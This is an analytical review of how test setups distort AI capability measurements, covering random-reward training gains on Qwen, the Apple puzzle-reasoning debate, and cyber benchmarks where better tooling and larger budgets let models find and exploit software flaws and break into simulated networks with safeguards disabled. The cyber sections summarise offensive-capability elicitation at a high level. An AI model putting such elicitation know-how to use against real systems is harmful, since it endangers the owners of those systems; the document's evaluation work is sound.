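The table shows how much of each gain remains when it is measured from different starting scores. It uses the final scores from *Spurious Rewards*, 70.8% with random rewards and 78.5% with correct ones.

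| How the untrained model was tested | Starting score | Gain from random rewards | Gain from correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues' setup | 49.4 | 21.4 | 29.1 |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues' setup | 64.3 | 6.5 | 14.2 |
| No template, average of 16 answers (Wu and colleagues) | 68.5 | 2.3 | 10.0 |
| Placeholder text as prompt | 68.8 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| No template, most probable token each time (Wu and colleagues) | 72.2 | −1.4 | 6.3 |

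The choice of baseline also changes how random rewards compare with correct ones. Random rewards first seemed to produce 74% of the gain that correct rewards did. Measured from a baseline of 64.3%, they produce 46% of it, and measured from the highest baseline, they produce no gain.

These subtractions are rough because Chandak and colleagues compared published scores from different test setups and didn't rerun any models. If a better prompt also raised the trained model's score, more of the gain would remain. The Spurious Rewards team replied that their results held across several prompts, which is good evidence that one unlucky prompt didn't create the whole effect. But a gain with each prompt doesn't establish that the trained model beats the untrained model's best score.

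### Finishing questions from memory

A model may also do well on MATH-500 because the problems were in its training data. To test this, Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 40% of each question. The model reproduced the rest of the question word for word in 39.2% of cases, and its continuation contained the right answer in 41.2%. Llama3.1-8B completed 0.6% of the questions. Qwen completed none of the questions in a version of LiveMathBench released after the model.

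This is much stronger evidence of contamination than a high score, since nobody can work out the missing 60% of a question by reasoning. *Spurious Rewards* already contained a hint of contamination. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data ended, all the rewards except the correct ones changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. AIME has very few questions, though, so these scores are noisy.

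Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, chains of 5 or 10 calculations with random numbers, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. The model improved steadily with correct rewards and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

They concluded that contamination was the main cause of the original gains, and that strong mathematical ability could not explain them. The second conclusion goes too far. Besides being new, the problems differ from those in MATH-500 because they require long decimal arithmetic. The model did this poorly at the start, and exact answers were so rare that the researchers had to give partial credit for close ones. Random rewards might fail on any task this hard, whether or not its problems had leaked into the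 training data.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorisation inside the trained Qwen model. They copied its internal signals into the untrained model, and signals from the middle layers restored many right answers. The same procedure did almost nothing in Llama. They could also raise or lower scores on contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening particular neurons. However, they treated any question that went from wrong to right during training as leaked, which could include questions the model had solved all along but answered in the wrong format.

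Scores on LiveMathBench rose slightly, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Memorisation can't easily explain that, and Yan and colleagues suggest the model had learned to lay out its solutions better.

The low baseline and contamination partly account for the same gains. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the chat template cut the model's accuracy on full MATH-500 questions from 72.2% to 50.6%. On questions cut to 40% of their length, accuracy fell from 41.2% to 10.0%, so the template was also suppressing recall. On LiveMathBench, where there was little to recall, the template lowered the score only from 7% to 5%. Training that undoes the template's effect would restore the model's recall of memorised answers along with the other accuracy it had lost, and the gain would be largest on MATH-500, the leaked benchmark.

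### Corrections to the corrections

Later experiments have weakened the case for clipping. Oertell and colleagues found that two algorithms without shortcuts such as clipping stayed flat under random rewards, as the theory predicts, but GRPO raised the score considerably with one random seed and lowered it considerably with another. In a toy problem with two equally good choices, GRPO drifted towards whichever was more likely at the start. That supports the proposed bias in principle, but a bias towards what a model already tends to do should not move the same model's score in opposite directions.

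Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that clipping affected only about one token in a thousand when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They calculated that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Lambert, by contrast, had reported that the team's own tests with and without clipping supported their explanation.

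Differences between the two groups' setups may explain the conflict, but the groups describe the original prompt differently. Chen and colleagues write that it left out the instruction to box the answer, while *Spurious Rewards* describes a system prompt that includes it.

Chen and colleagues also argued against contamination as the explanation, because random rewards helped other models. A Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before the run without clipping broke down. QwQ-32B improved on AIME problems. Neither is a clean test, because QwQ comes from the Qwen team, and the paper describes the models the Llama model was built from as contaminated in one passage and the Llama family as uncontaminated in another.

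Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. They define damage as the part of a correct reward's signal that right answers lose when rewards are set by coin toss. If n of G answers are right, the average damage is n(G − n)/G, which is 4 when 8 of 16 are right and 1.75 when 14 are. But under their definitions, n(G − n)/G is also the whole signal that correct rewards would have supplied, so random rewards remove all of it on average, whatever the model's accuracy. The formula helps explain why strong models' scores fluctuate less, but not why they rise.

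*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that leaked questions aren't necessary for these gains. The researchers used newly generated problems and two saved copies of an OLMo model, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after the developers had begun adding more specialised data. Both copies trained on identical answers with identical random rewards, in 16 runs each. When the later copy had written the answers, the earlier copy gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. Since the answers and rewards were the same, the difference must come from what each copy had already learned.

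In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and mark the final answer. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. They attribute the gains to dormant ability that training makes usable. Since the instruction also specifies the answer format, some of the improvement could come from learning that format.

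The largest reported numbers come from the best run in each group, so they don't show the typical gain. When the later copy trained on answers from the earlier one, its best run reached 80%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. Identifying the best run requires checking answers against a correct key, so a developer without one couldn't have known which run to keep.

### Which readings survive

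Wu and colleagues reproduced the original observation, so random rewards do raise Qwen's score in that setup. The claim that random rewards nearly match correct ones depends on the low baseline. Correct rewards lead by 7.7 points whatever the baseline, and only correct rewards produced steady improvement on Wu and colleagues' new problems. Anyone who concluded that correct feedback hardly matters overstated the result.

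The idea that training brought out something already present has held up better, but the hidden ability was less impressive than it first seemed. Changing the test setup could produce at least 14.9 of the 21.4 points, and some of what training brought out was memory of the test. Contamination alone can't be the general explanation, given the OLMo results. The role of clipping remains disputed, and code explains at most about half of the original gain.

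In February 2026, Shao and colleagues revised the abstract of *Spurious Rewards* to name clipping as the mechanism. The abstract still opens with the claim that spurious rewards can elicit strong mathematical reasoning, but it now ends with a warning that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* also recommends a random-reward run as a control for new training methods. If a new reward does no better than a random one on the same model, the gain is not evidence that the model learned anything from the new reward.

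## Puzzle tests: failures read as a limit on reasoning

In the random-reward experiments, a test setup poorly suited to the untrained model made it look weaker than it was. A dispute over puzzles in June 2025 raised the same suspicion about reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), reported that these models scored zero on larger versions of some well-known puzzles. The researchers preferred puzzles to mathematics benchmarks because they could raise the difficulty one step at a time and worry less about contamination.

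### Four puzzles

In the Tower of Hanoi, N disks of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the player has to move the other N − 1 disks to the spare peg, then move them again onto the largest disk once it is on the third peg. Each extra disk therefore doubles the length of the shortest solution and adds one move, so the shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves. Three disks take 7 moves, 10 take 1,023 and 15 take 32,767.

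In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue checkers swap sides along a line with one gap, which takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks.

The models had to list every move without running code, and a simulator checked the list. One illegal move counted as failure. Each model answered each puzzle 25 times, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer.

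Every reasoning model's accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles were large enough. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at 7 or 8 disks. It came much earlier on Checker Jumping, at about four checkers a side (24 moves), and on River Crossing, at three pairs (11 moves). Two other results seemed to be even stronger evidence of a limit on reasoning. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. When the researchers put a solution algorithm in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same sizes.

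Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds". Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, asked in a headline whether the paper was "a knockout blow for LLMs". In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Willison (2025) thought the paper got far more attention than it deserved, because its title appealed to people who already considered language models overhyped.

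A model could score zero because it knew no method for solving the puzzle, because it made a mistake while carrying one out, or because it stopped before writing the whole solution. The simulator gave all three failures the same score, but only the lack of a method would clearly support the broad conclusion that people drew.

### Lawsen's token estimates

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) replied the same month that the failures came mainly from the design of the tests. Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, wrote most of the reply. In the first version, Lawsen argued that the Tower of Hanoi runs systematically exceeded the models' output limits. This argument assumed that a model rewrites its whole list of moves each time it adds one. The table compares the output length under that assumption with the length of a list written once, at Lawsen's figure of 10 tokens per move.

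| Disks | Moves | Tokens to write the list once | Tokens to rewrite it after every move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 630 | 20,160 |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 81,280 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 326,400 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 5.2 million |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 84 million |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 336 million |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 5.4 billion |

If models rewrote the list each time, they would run out of tokens at 7 disks, almost exactly where they began to fail. Readers pointed out that the models don't rewrite the list, so the match was a coincidence. The second version of the reply said only that the runs "risk exceeding" the token limits, which it now put at 12 or 13 disks. According to a footnote, a human reviewer had suggested the mistaken assumption, and Claude's original draft had assumed that token use grew more slowly.

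Even with the corrected estimate, part of Apple's test is invalid, because no model could have written out the moves for 13 or more disks within 64,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues removed those sizes from their revised paper. But the token limit can't explain the failures at 8 disks, since even a model that wrote the list once while reasoning and again in its answer would have had room for the 11-disk solution. Shojaee and colleagues add in the revised paper that the first wrong move typically came after 40 to 50 moves with 8 disks and after about 100 with 10, only about 1,000 tokens into the list. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also asked models for complete Tower of Hanoi solutions in one answer, and none of the answers reached the token limit.

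Lawsen raised a smaller objection about Blocks World. The prompt required the shortest solution, which can be far harder to find than a valid one, but the simulator accepted any valid solution. The revised Apple paper removes that requirement from the prompt.

### River Crossing puzzles with no solution

Lawsen was right that some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles were impossible, because six or more pairs can't get across in a boat for three. A model that correctly refused to solve one would have scored zero, although Lawsen gives no example of a model doing so. Shojaee and colleagues also dropped these sizes, explaining that larger groups need a boat for four, which changes the nature of the problem.

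The impossible puzzles don't explain why failures began at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved with a two-person boat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could get only about four moves into the solution. Shojaee and colleagues also print an attempt with just two pairs, in which the model rejected legal moves as unsafe, then made an illegal move without detecting it and declared its answer correct. An output limit can't cause a model to misapply the rules like this.

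In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles and 10 attempts at each. The model had little trouble with a boat for two, so even in 2025 not all reasoning models failed at three pairs. It also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four.

Solving the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four is easier than it sounds. Two pairs can cross together and one pair can return to fetch the next, so nobody is ever separated from their own agent. Repeating this routine takes 2N − 3 crossings for N pairs, or 197 for 100. The result shows that a model can write a long, correct list when the pattern is simple, but it is weak evidence about planning. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences work. The replication makes its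 own slip in describing puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat for three as easier, since by its criterion they have no solution.

### Writing the program instead of the moves

To find out whether models know how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, Lawsen asked several of them for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. There were too few trials for firm statistics, and the models may have remembered the program, since Shojaee and colleagues point out that standard solutions are probably in the training data. But even if they remembered it, they know a method, so they can't be failing on the Tower of Hanoi because they lack one. The test doesn't show whether they can carry out the method themselves, because a computer runs the program.

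Apple's experiment with the supplied algorithm fits this explanation, because models that already know how to solve the puzzle should gain nothing from being told again. Shojaee and colleagues repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, which they thought models were less likely to know, and again saw no meaningful improvement. They took this as evidence that models are bad at executing logical steps in general. However, the algorithm they supplied for Checker Jumping tries every possible move and backs up whenever it reaches a dead end. Following it step by step requires a long search, so the experiment doesn't show what a model could do with an efficient method.

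### Models that give up

Lawsen's second version relied more on the argument that models choose to stop early. It quoted a model's answer from someone else's replication: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here."

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave six models 270 Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 disks, all within the models' token limits. A panel of language models then separated the failures in which a model gave up, saying the task was too long, from those in which it tried and got the answer wrong.

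| Model | Share of failures where it gave up | Share where it tried and failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 58.4% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 80.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 94.9% |

The two models that mostly gave up are the ones Apple studied most closely. This supports Lawsen's revised argument for those models, but not for the other four. Shojaee and colleagues analysed only answers in the requested format, which could have excluded many answers in which a model gave up. This may help reconcile Lawsen's argument with Apple's evidence of early wrong moves.

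A model that gives up might have failed even if it had continued. Igbinedion and colleagues partly addressed this by training a model on correct solutions that contained no worries about length. Such worries became less than half as common, and accuracy improved more than after training on all the correct solutions. At least some of the giving up was therefore a habit that training could change.

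It's less clear that giving up explains why the models in Apple's tests wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles. Among the wrong answers Igbinedion and colleagues collected, those that expressed worry about length used more tokens than the others.

### Eight disks, a few moves at a time

To test whether long answers were the main obstacle, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position it had reached. According to The Decoder, this worked reasonably well up to seven disks, but from about eight the model failed consistently, as the models in Apple's study had. Two copies of Gemini taking turns did even worse, struggling from four disks onwards. They often cycled through legal moves without getting closer to a solution. They kept using tokens as the puzzles got harder, so greater effort alone didn't fix the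 problem.

This evidence is modest, since it comes from one model and 10 attempts per puzzle size, but it points to mistakes in choosing moves. Even rare mistakes could cause these failures. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will solve five disks in 73% of attempts, seven in 28%, eight in 8% and 10 almost never. The same compounding of errors made GPT-3's arithmetic seem to improve suddenly.

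Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random token sampling caused the failures. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which removes this randomness, and it solved none of the 8-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2% under normal sampling. Random sampling was therefore not the cause. The experiment doesn't rule out mistakes that the model makes every time.

### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) removed nearly every difficulty except applying the method. For each move, they made a fresh call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does no extended reasoning. The prompt contained a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. The model had no tools, but an ordinary program passed the results from one call to the next.

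The program kept querying the model until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these were more often wrong. This way, the system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error.

Suppose each call gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. If voting continues until one answer leads by k votes, the wrong answer wins with probability 1/(1 + (p/(1 − p))^k). The model was wrong on roughly one call in a thousand, so p = 0.999. With k = 3, the chance of choosing a wrong move is about one in a billion, and the chance of making at least one wrong move in the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. Without voting, the model would have almost no chance of finishing. The formula assumes that repeated calls don't share the same mistake, which wasn't quite true,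 since one move took 18 rounds of voting.

The experiment shows that even a weak model can apply the method one step at a time. It doesn't test whether a model could find the method or would think to split up the task, because the researchers did both. Meyerson and colleagues mention that, when asked for a strategy, models most often suggested the one in the prompt.

The error rate per move stayed about the same as Meyerson and colleagues added disks. In Apple's tests, by contrast, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on five disks but usually went wrong by about move 100 on 10. A constant error rate high enough to cause the 10-disk failures would also have spoiled about a quarter of the five-disk solutions. The accumulating text in long answers may have made each move less reliable, although the two studies used different models and prompts.

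### Hard steps in Checker Jumping

Voting works less well when a model keeps making the same mistake. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models an efficient strategy for Checker Jumping and again asked for one move per call, without tools. GPT-5.2 and o4-mini, both set to low reasoning effort, made almost no errors on most steps. But on a few steps of the larger puzzles they were wrong more than half the time, so a majority vote chose the wrong answer.

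The models usually picked the right move and then wrote down the resulting board incorrectly. On its hardest steps, o4-mini left a checker out of a long row of identical red ones, while GPT-5.2 added one to a row of blue ones. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers, like the disks in the Tower of Hanoi, might help, but they did not test this. The models' errors on the Tower of Hanoi were mostly wrong moves, even though the strategy was in the prompt.

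As a remedy, they had the model plan eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed, and combined votes from plans that started at neighbouring positions. This way, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 13 to 16 checkers a side, and 80% of those with 17, which take 323 moves. The models Apple tested had collapsed at 24 moves. However, the largest puzzles took about 43.5 million tokens per solution, so making a model's execution reliable this way takes a lot of computation.

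### What a sudden collapse can show

Models from late 2025 still failed on large puzzles when they worked alone. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT-5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy again fell sharply beyond a certain level of difficulty, often by more than 50%.

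Utsho and colleagues reasoned that a model using a real algorithm should get worse gradually, while one relying on rough patterns should fail abruptly. They concluded that current models rely on brittle shortcuts. But their paper includes a formula from the debate over emergent abilities that undermines this inference: if each step is correct with probability p, the chance of getting all L steps right is p^L. In the Tower of Hanoi, L roughly doubles with every disk, so the accuracy of a model that follows the correct algorithm with a small, constant error rate will also collapse within a few disks.

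Shojaee and colleagues defend their ban on code by comparing it to a mathematics exam in which a teacher wants to see whether students can integrate by hand. The ban is reasonable for measuring how well models carry out long procedures unaided, and their observation about that has held up. But their first interpretation underestimated the models' general ability to reason. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models knew a method but made mistakes in long runs or gave up. Lawsen's reply overcorrected by attributing nearly all the failures to the tests. The strongest evidence of a deeper weakness comes from River Crossing, where some of the 2025 models broke the rules within a few moves. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro could already solve the puzzle on which those models first failed.

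## Cyber evaluations: weak test setups that hid ability

An attacker can use any software and try as often as they like, so a ban on code like Apple's would make little sense in a security test. But in 2024 a prominent cyber benchmark gave models no tools and no room to reason. Its developers took the low scores to mean that models were unlikely to change how people attack or defend software.

### CyberSecEval 2

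*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta, 2024) tested whether language models could find and use flaws in software. Each task was a short program with a planted flaw, and the model had to write an input that triggered it. A generator produced most of the programs at random, so models couldn't have memorised the answers. It also produced a working solution for each one, so those tasks were certain to be solvable. The benchmark therefore avoided two problems that later undermined SWE-bench Verified.

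One group of tests dealt with buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for some data. A full solution scored 1 and a partial one 0.5. Most models scored 0, and GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, at 0.05. On the database tests, most models again scored 0, though GPT-4 reached 20%.

Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states". But they thought scores might rise as coding ability improved, because models that were better at coding in general had also scored higher.

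### Project Naptime

Sergei Glazunov and Mark Brand work at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in software. In June 2024 they reran two groups of Meta's tests because they thought the setup made the tasks unrealistically hard (Glazunov and Brand, 2024). Meta had given the model the whole program in the prompt and told it to reply with only the answer, so it couldn't write out any reasoning. The model also couldn't run the program to see what an input did, or use a calculator for the exact arithmetic that some tasks required. On the buffer overflow tests, Meta didn't tell the model that it had to exploit a flaw. Meta also averaged the scores of separate answers, whereas an attacker can see whether an input worked and try another.

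Glazunov and Brand's own system, Project Naptime, let the model reason at length, look up parts of the code, run Python scripts and use a debugger to see what the program was doing as it ran. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps, and the system automatically checked whether an answer worked. The table shows the average scores on the buffer overflow tests. Where a model had 20 attempts, its best one counted.

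| Setup | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.99 |

GPT-4 Turbo needed only 10 attempts to reach a score of 1.00. Published scores rose 20-fold between April and June, though nobody had trained a better model.

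Glazunov and Brand still thought models needed substantial progress before they could make a real difference to security researchers' daily work. Exercises like Meta's always contain a flaw, and the model always reaches it in the same way, while much of real security research is working out where to look. Bhatt and colleagues may therefore have been right about the practical threat in 2024. But their scores were poor evidence of that, since a model that could solve every buffer overflow test with ordinary tools had scored 0.05 without them.

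The benchmark also set a misleading standard for success. Bhatt and colleagues had written that reliably solving such tests would indicate "a significant breakthrough in exploiting vulnerabilities". GPT-4 Turbo met that standard on the buffer overflow tests within two months, but Project Zero still described its abilities as rather basic.

By November 2024, a successor to Naptime called Big Sleep had found a previously unreported flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw before it reached a released version. Willison (2024) notes that Big Sleep was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had scored 0.01 with Meta's prompt. The Big Sleep team called the results "highly experimental" (quoted in Hasnain, *From Naptime to Big Sleep*). They thought a fuzzer (a program that feeds software huge numbers of inputs until something breaks) would probably do at least as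 well if tailored to the target. The models could do real security work, but they may have added little to what existing tools offered.

### A score of 0.76 that fell to 0.55

Project Zero's post also contains an overstated result. In the second group of tests, on more advanced memory flaws, the model had to make a program crash. The post's introduction reports that Naptime raised the top score from 0.24 to 0.76, which GPT-4 Turbo reached with 20 attempts. When Glazunov and Brand reviewed the results, they found that some of the generated programs had a much easier, unintended way to crash. They removed it and ran the tests again, and GPT-4 Turbo's score fell to 0.55. Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell only from 0.60 to 0.58, which put it ahead.

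Some of the remaining gain came from better scoring. Glazunov and Brand had added a standard tool that detects memory errors more consistently. With Meta's prompt and one attempt, the tool alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on the original tests from 0.16 to 0.32. On the corrected tests, with the same detection tool and 20 attempts in both setups, the model scored 0.32 with Meta's prompt and 0.55 with Naptime. So the Naptime setup itself added 23 points, less than half of the 52-point rise cited in the introduction.

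A newer benchmark may also overstate ability. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have known the older flaws from its training data, or the newer ones may have been harder.

### School-level hacking challenges

A similar correction followed on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 capture-the-flag challenges from a practice site for high-school students. In each challenge, the player has to find a piece of text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. The benchmark's creators solved 40 of the challenges with GPT-4 in 2023. In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of the 81 it tried, and suggested that models had little ability to exploit security flaws.

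In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) solved 81 of 85 challenges (95%). They had excluded 15 others that were impossible in their setup, mostly because those challenges needed unavailable internet resources. They contrast their result with DeepMind's 29%, but the comparison exaggerates the elicitation gap because they used newer models, GPT-4o and o1-preview.

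Their results for GPT-4o alone allow a fairer comparison. With the benchmark's basic agent (the software that passes a model's commands to a computer and returns the results), GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 challenges with one attempt at each and 43 with ten. With the improved agent and five attempts, it solved 79. So GPT-4o could solve at least 36 challenges that had looked too hard for it.

The improvements were simple. The new agent had the model write down a thought before each command and make a plan partway through. It also gave the model 30 turns instead of 10, a fuller record of earlier commands, and more preinstalled software. Turtayev and colleagues considered the written thoughts the most important change. They then removed other parts one at a time. The agent solved eight fewer challenges with the benchmark's original, looser output format, four fewer with 10 turns, and three fewer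 without the planning step or without the extra software. These drops may be small partly because the agent still had five attempts at each challenge, which could make up for a missing part.

Turtayev and colleagues suspected contamination because an agent sometimes submitted the answer to a different challenge. When they asked an agent to submit answers without solving the challenges, it got nine right. They thought seven of these were easy, but couldn't rule out that some challenges had leaked into the training data. Even if memory explains all nine, the improved agent solved at least 72 of the other 76. Undetected leaks could have helped with those too, though they wouldn't easily explain why the same model did so much better with a different agent.

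### What each part of the gap is worth

The contributions of tools and repeated attempts to an elicitation gap don't simply add up. On the buffer overflow tests, 20 attempts alone added 0.18 to GPT-4 Turbo's score, Naptime's tools and reasoning space alone added 0.69, and the two together added 0.98. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, attempts alone added 0.01 and Naptime alone added 0.39, but together they again added 0.98, so more than half of Gemini's gain appeared only when it had both.

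Glazunov and Brand also expected scores with Meta's prompt to level off at around 0.50, however many attempts a model made, because every success in those runs was a partial solution worth 0.5.

How much the tools help depends on the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 in 20 attempts without Naptime and 0.21 with it. Smaller models often couldn't complete the whole sequence of reading the code, writing a script, running it and reporting the result. A researcher who had tested Naptime only on GPT-3.5 Turbo would have found almost no elicitation gap.

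When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence to the Naptime prompt telling the model to find a vulnerability and exploit it, Gemini 1.5 Flash's best-of-20 score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. The model had apparently scored lower before because it didn't know what the task was.

A larger computing budget lets a model take more steps in each attempt. When Glazunov and Brand raised the limit from 16 steps to 32, keeping the number of attempts at 20, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the advanced memory tests rose from about 0.6 to 0.76.

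The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, later studied much larger token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. An average run with the larger budget cost only about $10. AISI also found that tasks that take human experts longer tend to need more tokens, so a fixed limit is most likely to hide success on the hardest tasks.

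The effect of further training is the hardest to measure, because training can teach a model new skills as well as bring out existing ones. The closest available figures come from AISI's tests of two versions of the same model on simulated networks.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for models to attack. One of these, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a small company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its performance was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

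The test network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the test did not penalise Mythos Preview for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

Mythos Preview couldn't complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office computers on the way, so its failure was little evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

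The following month, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones is weak evidence by itself. If both versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance would produce a difference at least that large more than a third of the time. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely, but the results don't show whether the extra training taught the model something new or made its existing skills more reliable.

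### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges. One of these, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research, with stronger security and no planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run, without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which lost a twelfth run to an unrelated technical fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

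AISI had spent five months building the range, and the Astra models solved it the first time it was used. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as expecting it "to hold for a lot longer". The five hours in the headline is the time of the fastest run. Thesis9 notes that some coverage compared this with the five months of work on the range, which compares the time taken to pass a test with the time taken to build it.

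The test conditions limit what we can conclude from the result about real attacks. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, explains that AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the scores don't apply to the public versions. Disabling them is a sensible way to measure ability, because otherwise a refusal would count as a failure.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists further limits. The network's computers had automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. One Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked recent security updates. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but were in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold in the network.

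The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services or real users, so a model had less to search but fewer ways to break in. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

Success in these conditions is strong evidence that the models can get through a fairly well-secured network on their own when no one is actively defending it. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is weaker evidence that it can't, since AISI acknowledges that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

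### New ability or better elicitation

The models stayed the same in Project Zero's experiments, so better elicitation and corrected scoring explain the gains. On InterCode-CTF, they explain most of GPT-4o's improvement but only part of the difference between DeepMind's 29% and the later 95%.

The rise since then includes a great deal of new ability, as newer models did better in several comparisons that kept the setup fixed. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview completed six more steps than Claude Opus 4.6 with the same budget of 100 million tokens. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in the company's FrontierCyber tests, which use real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

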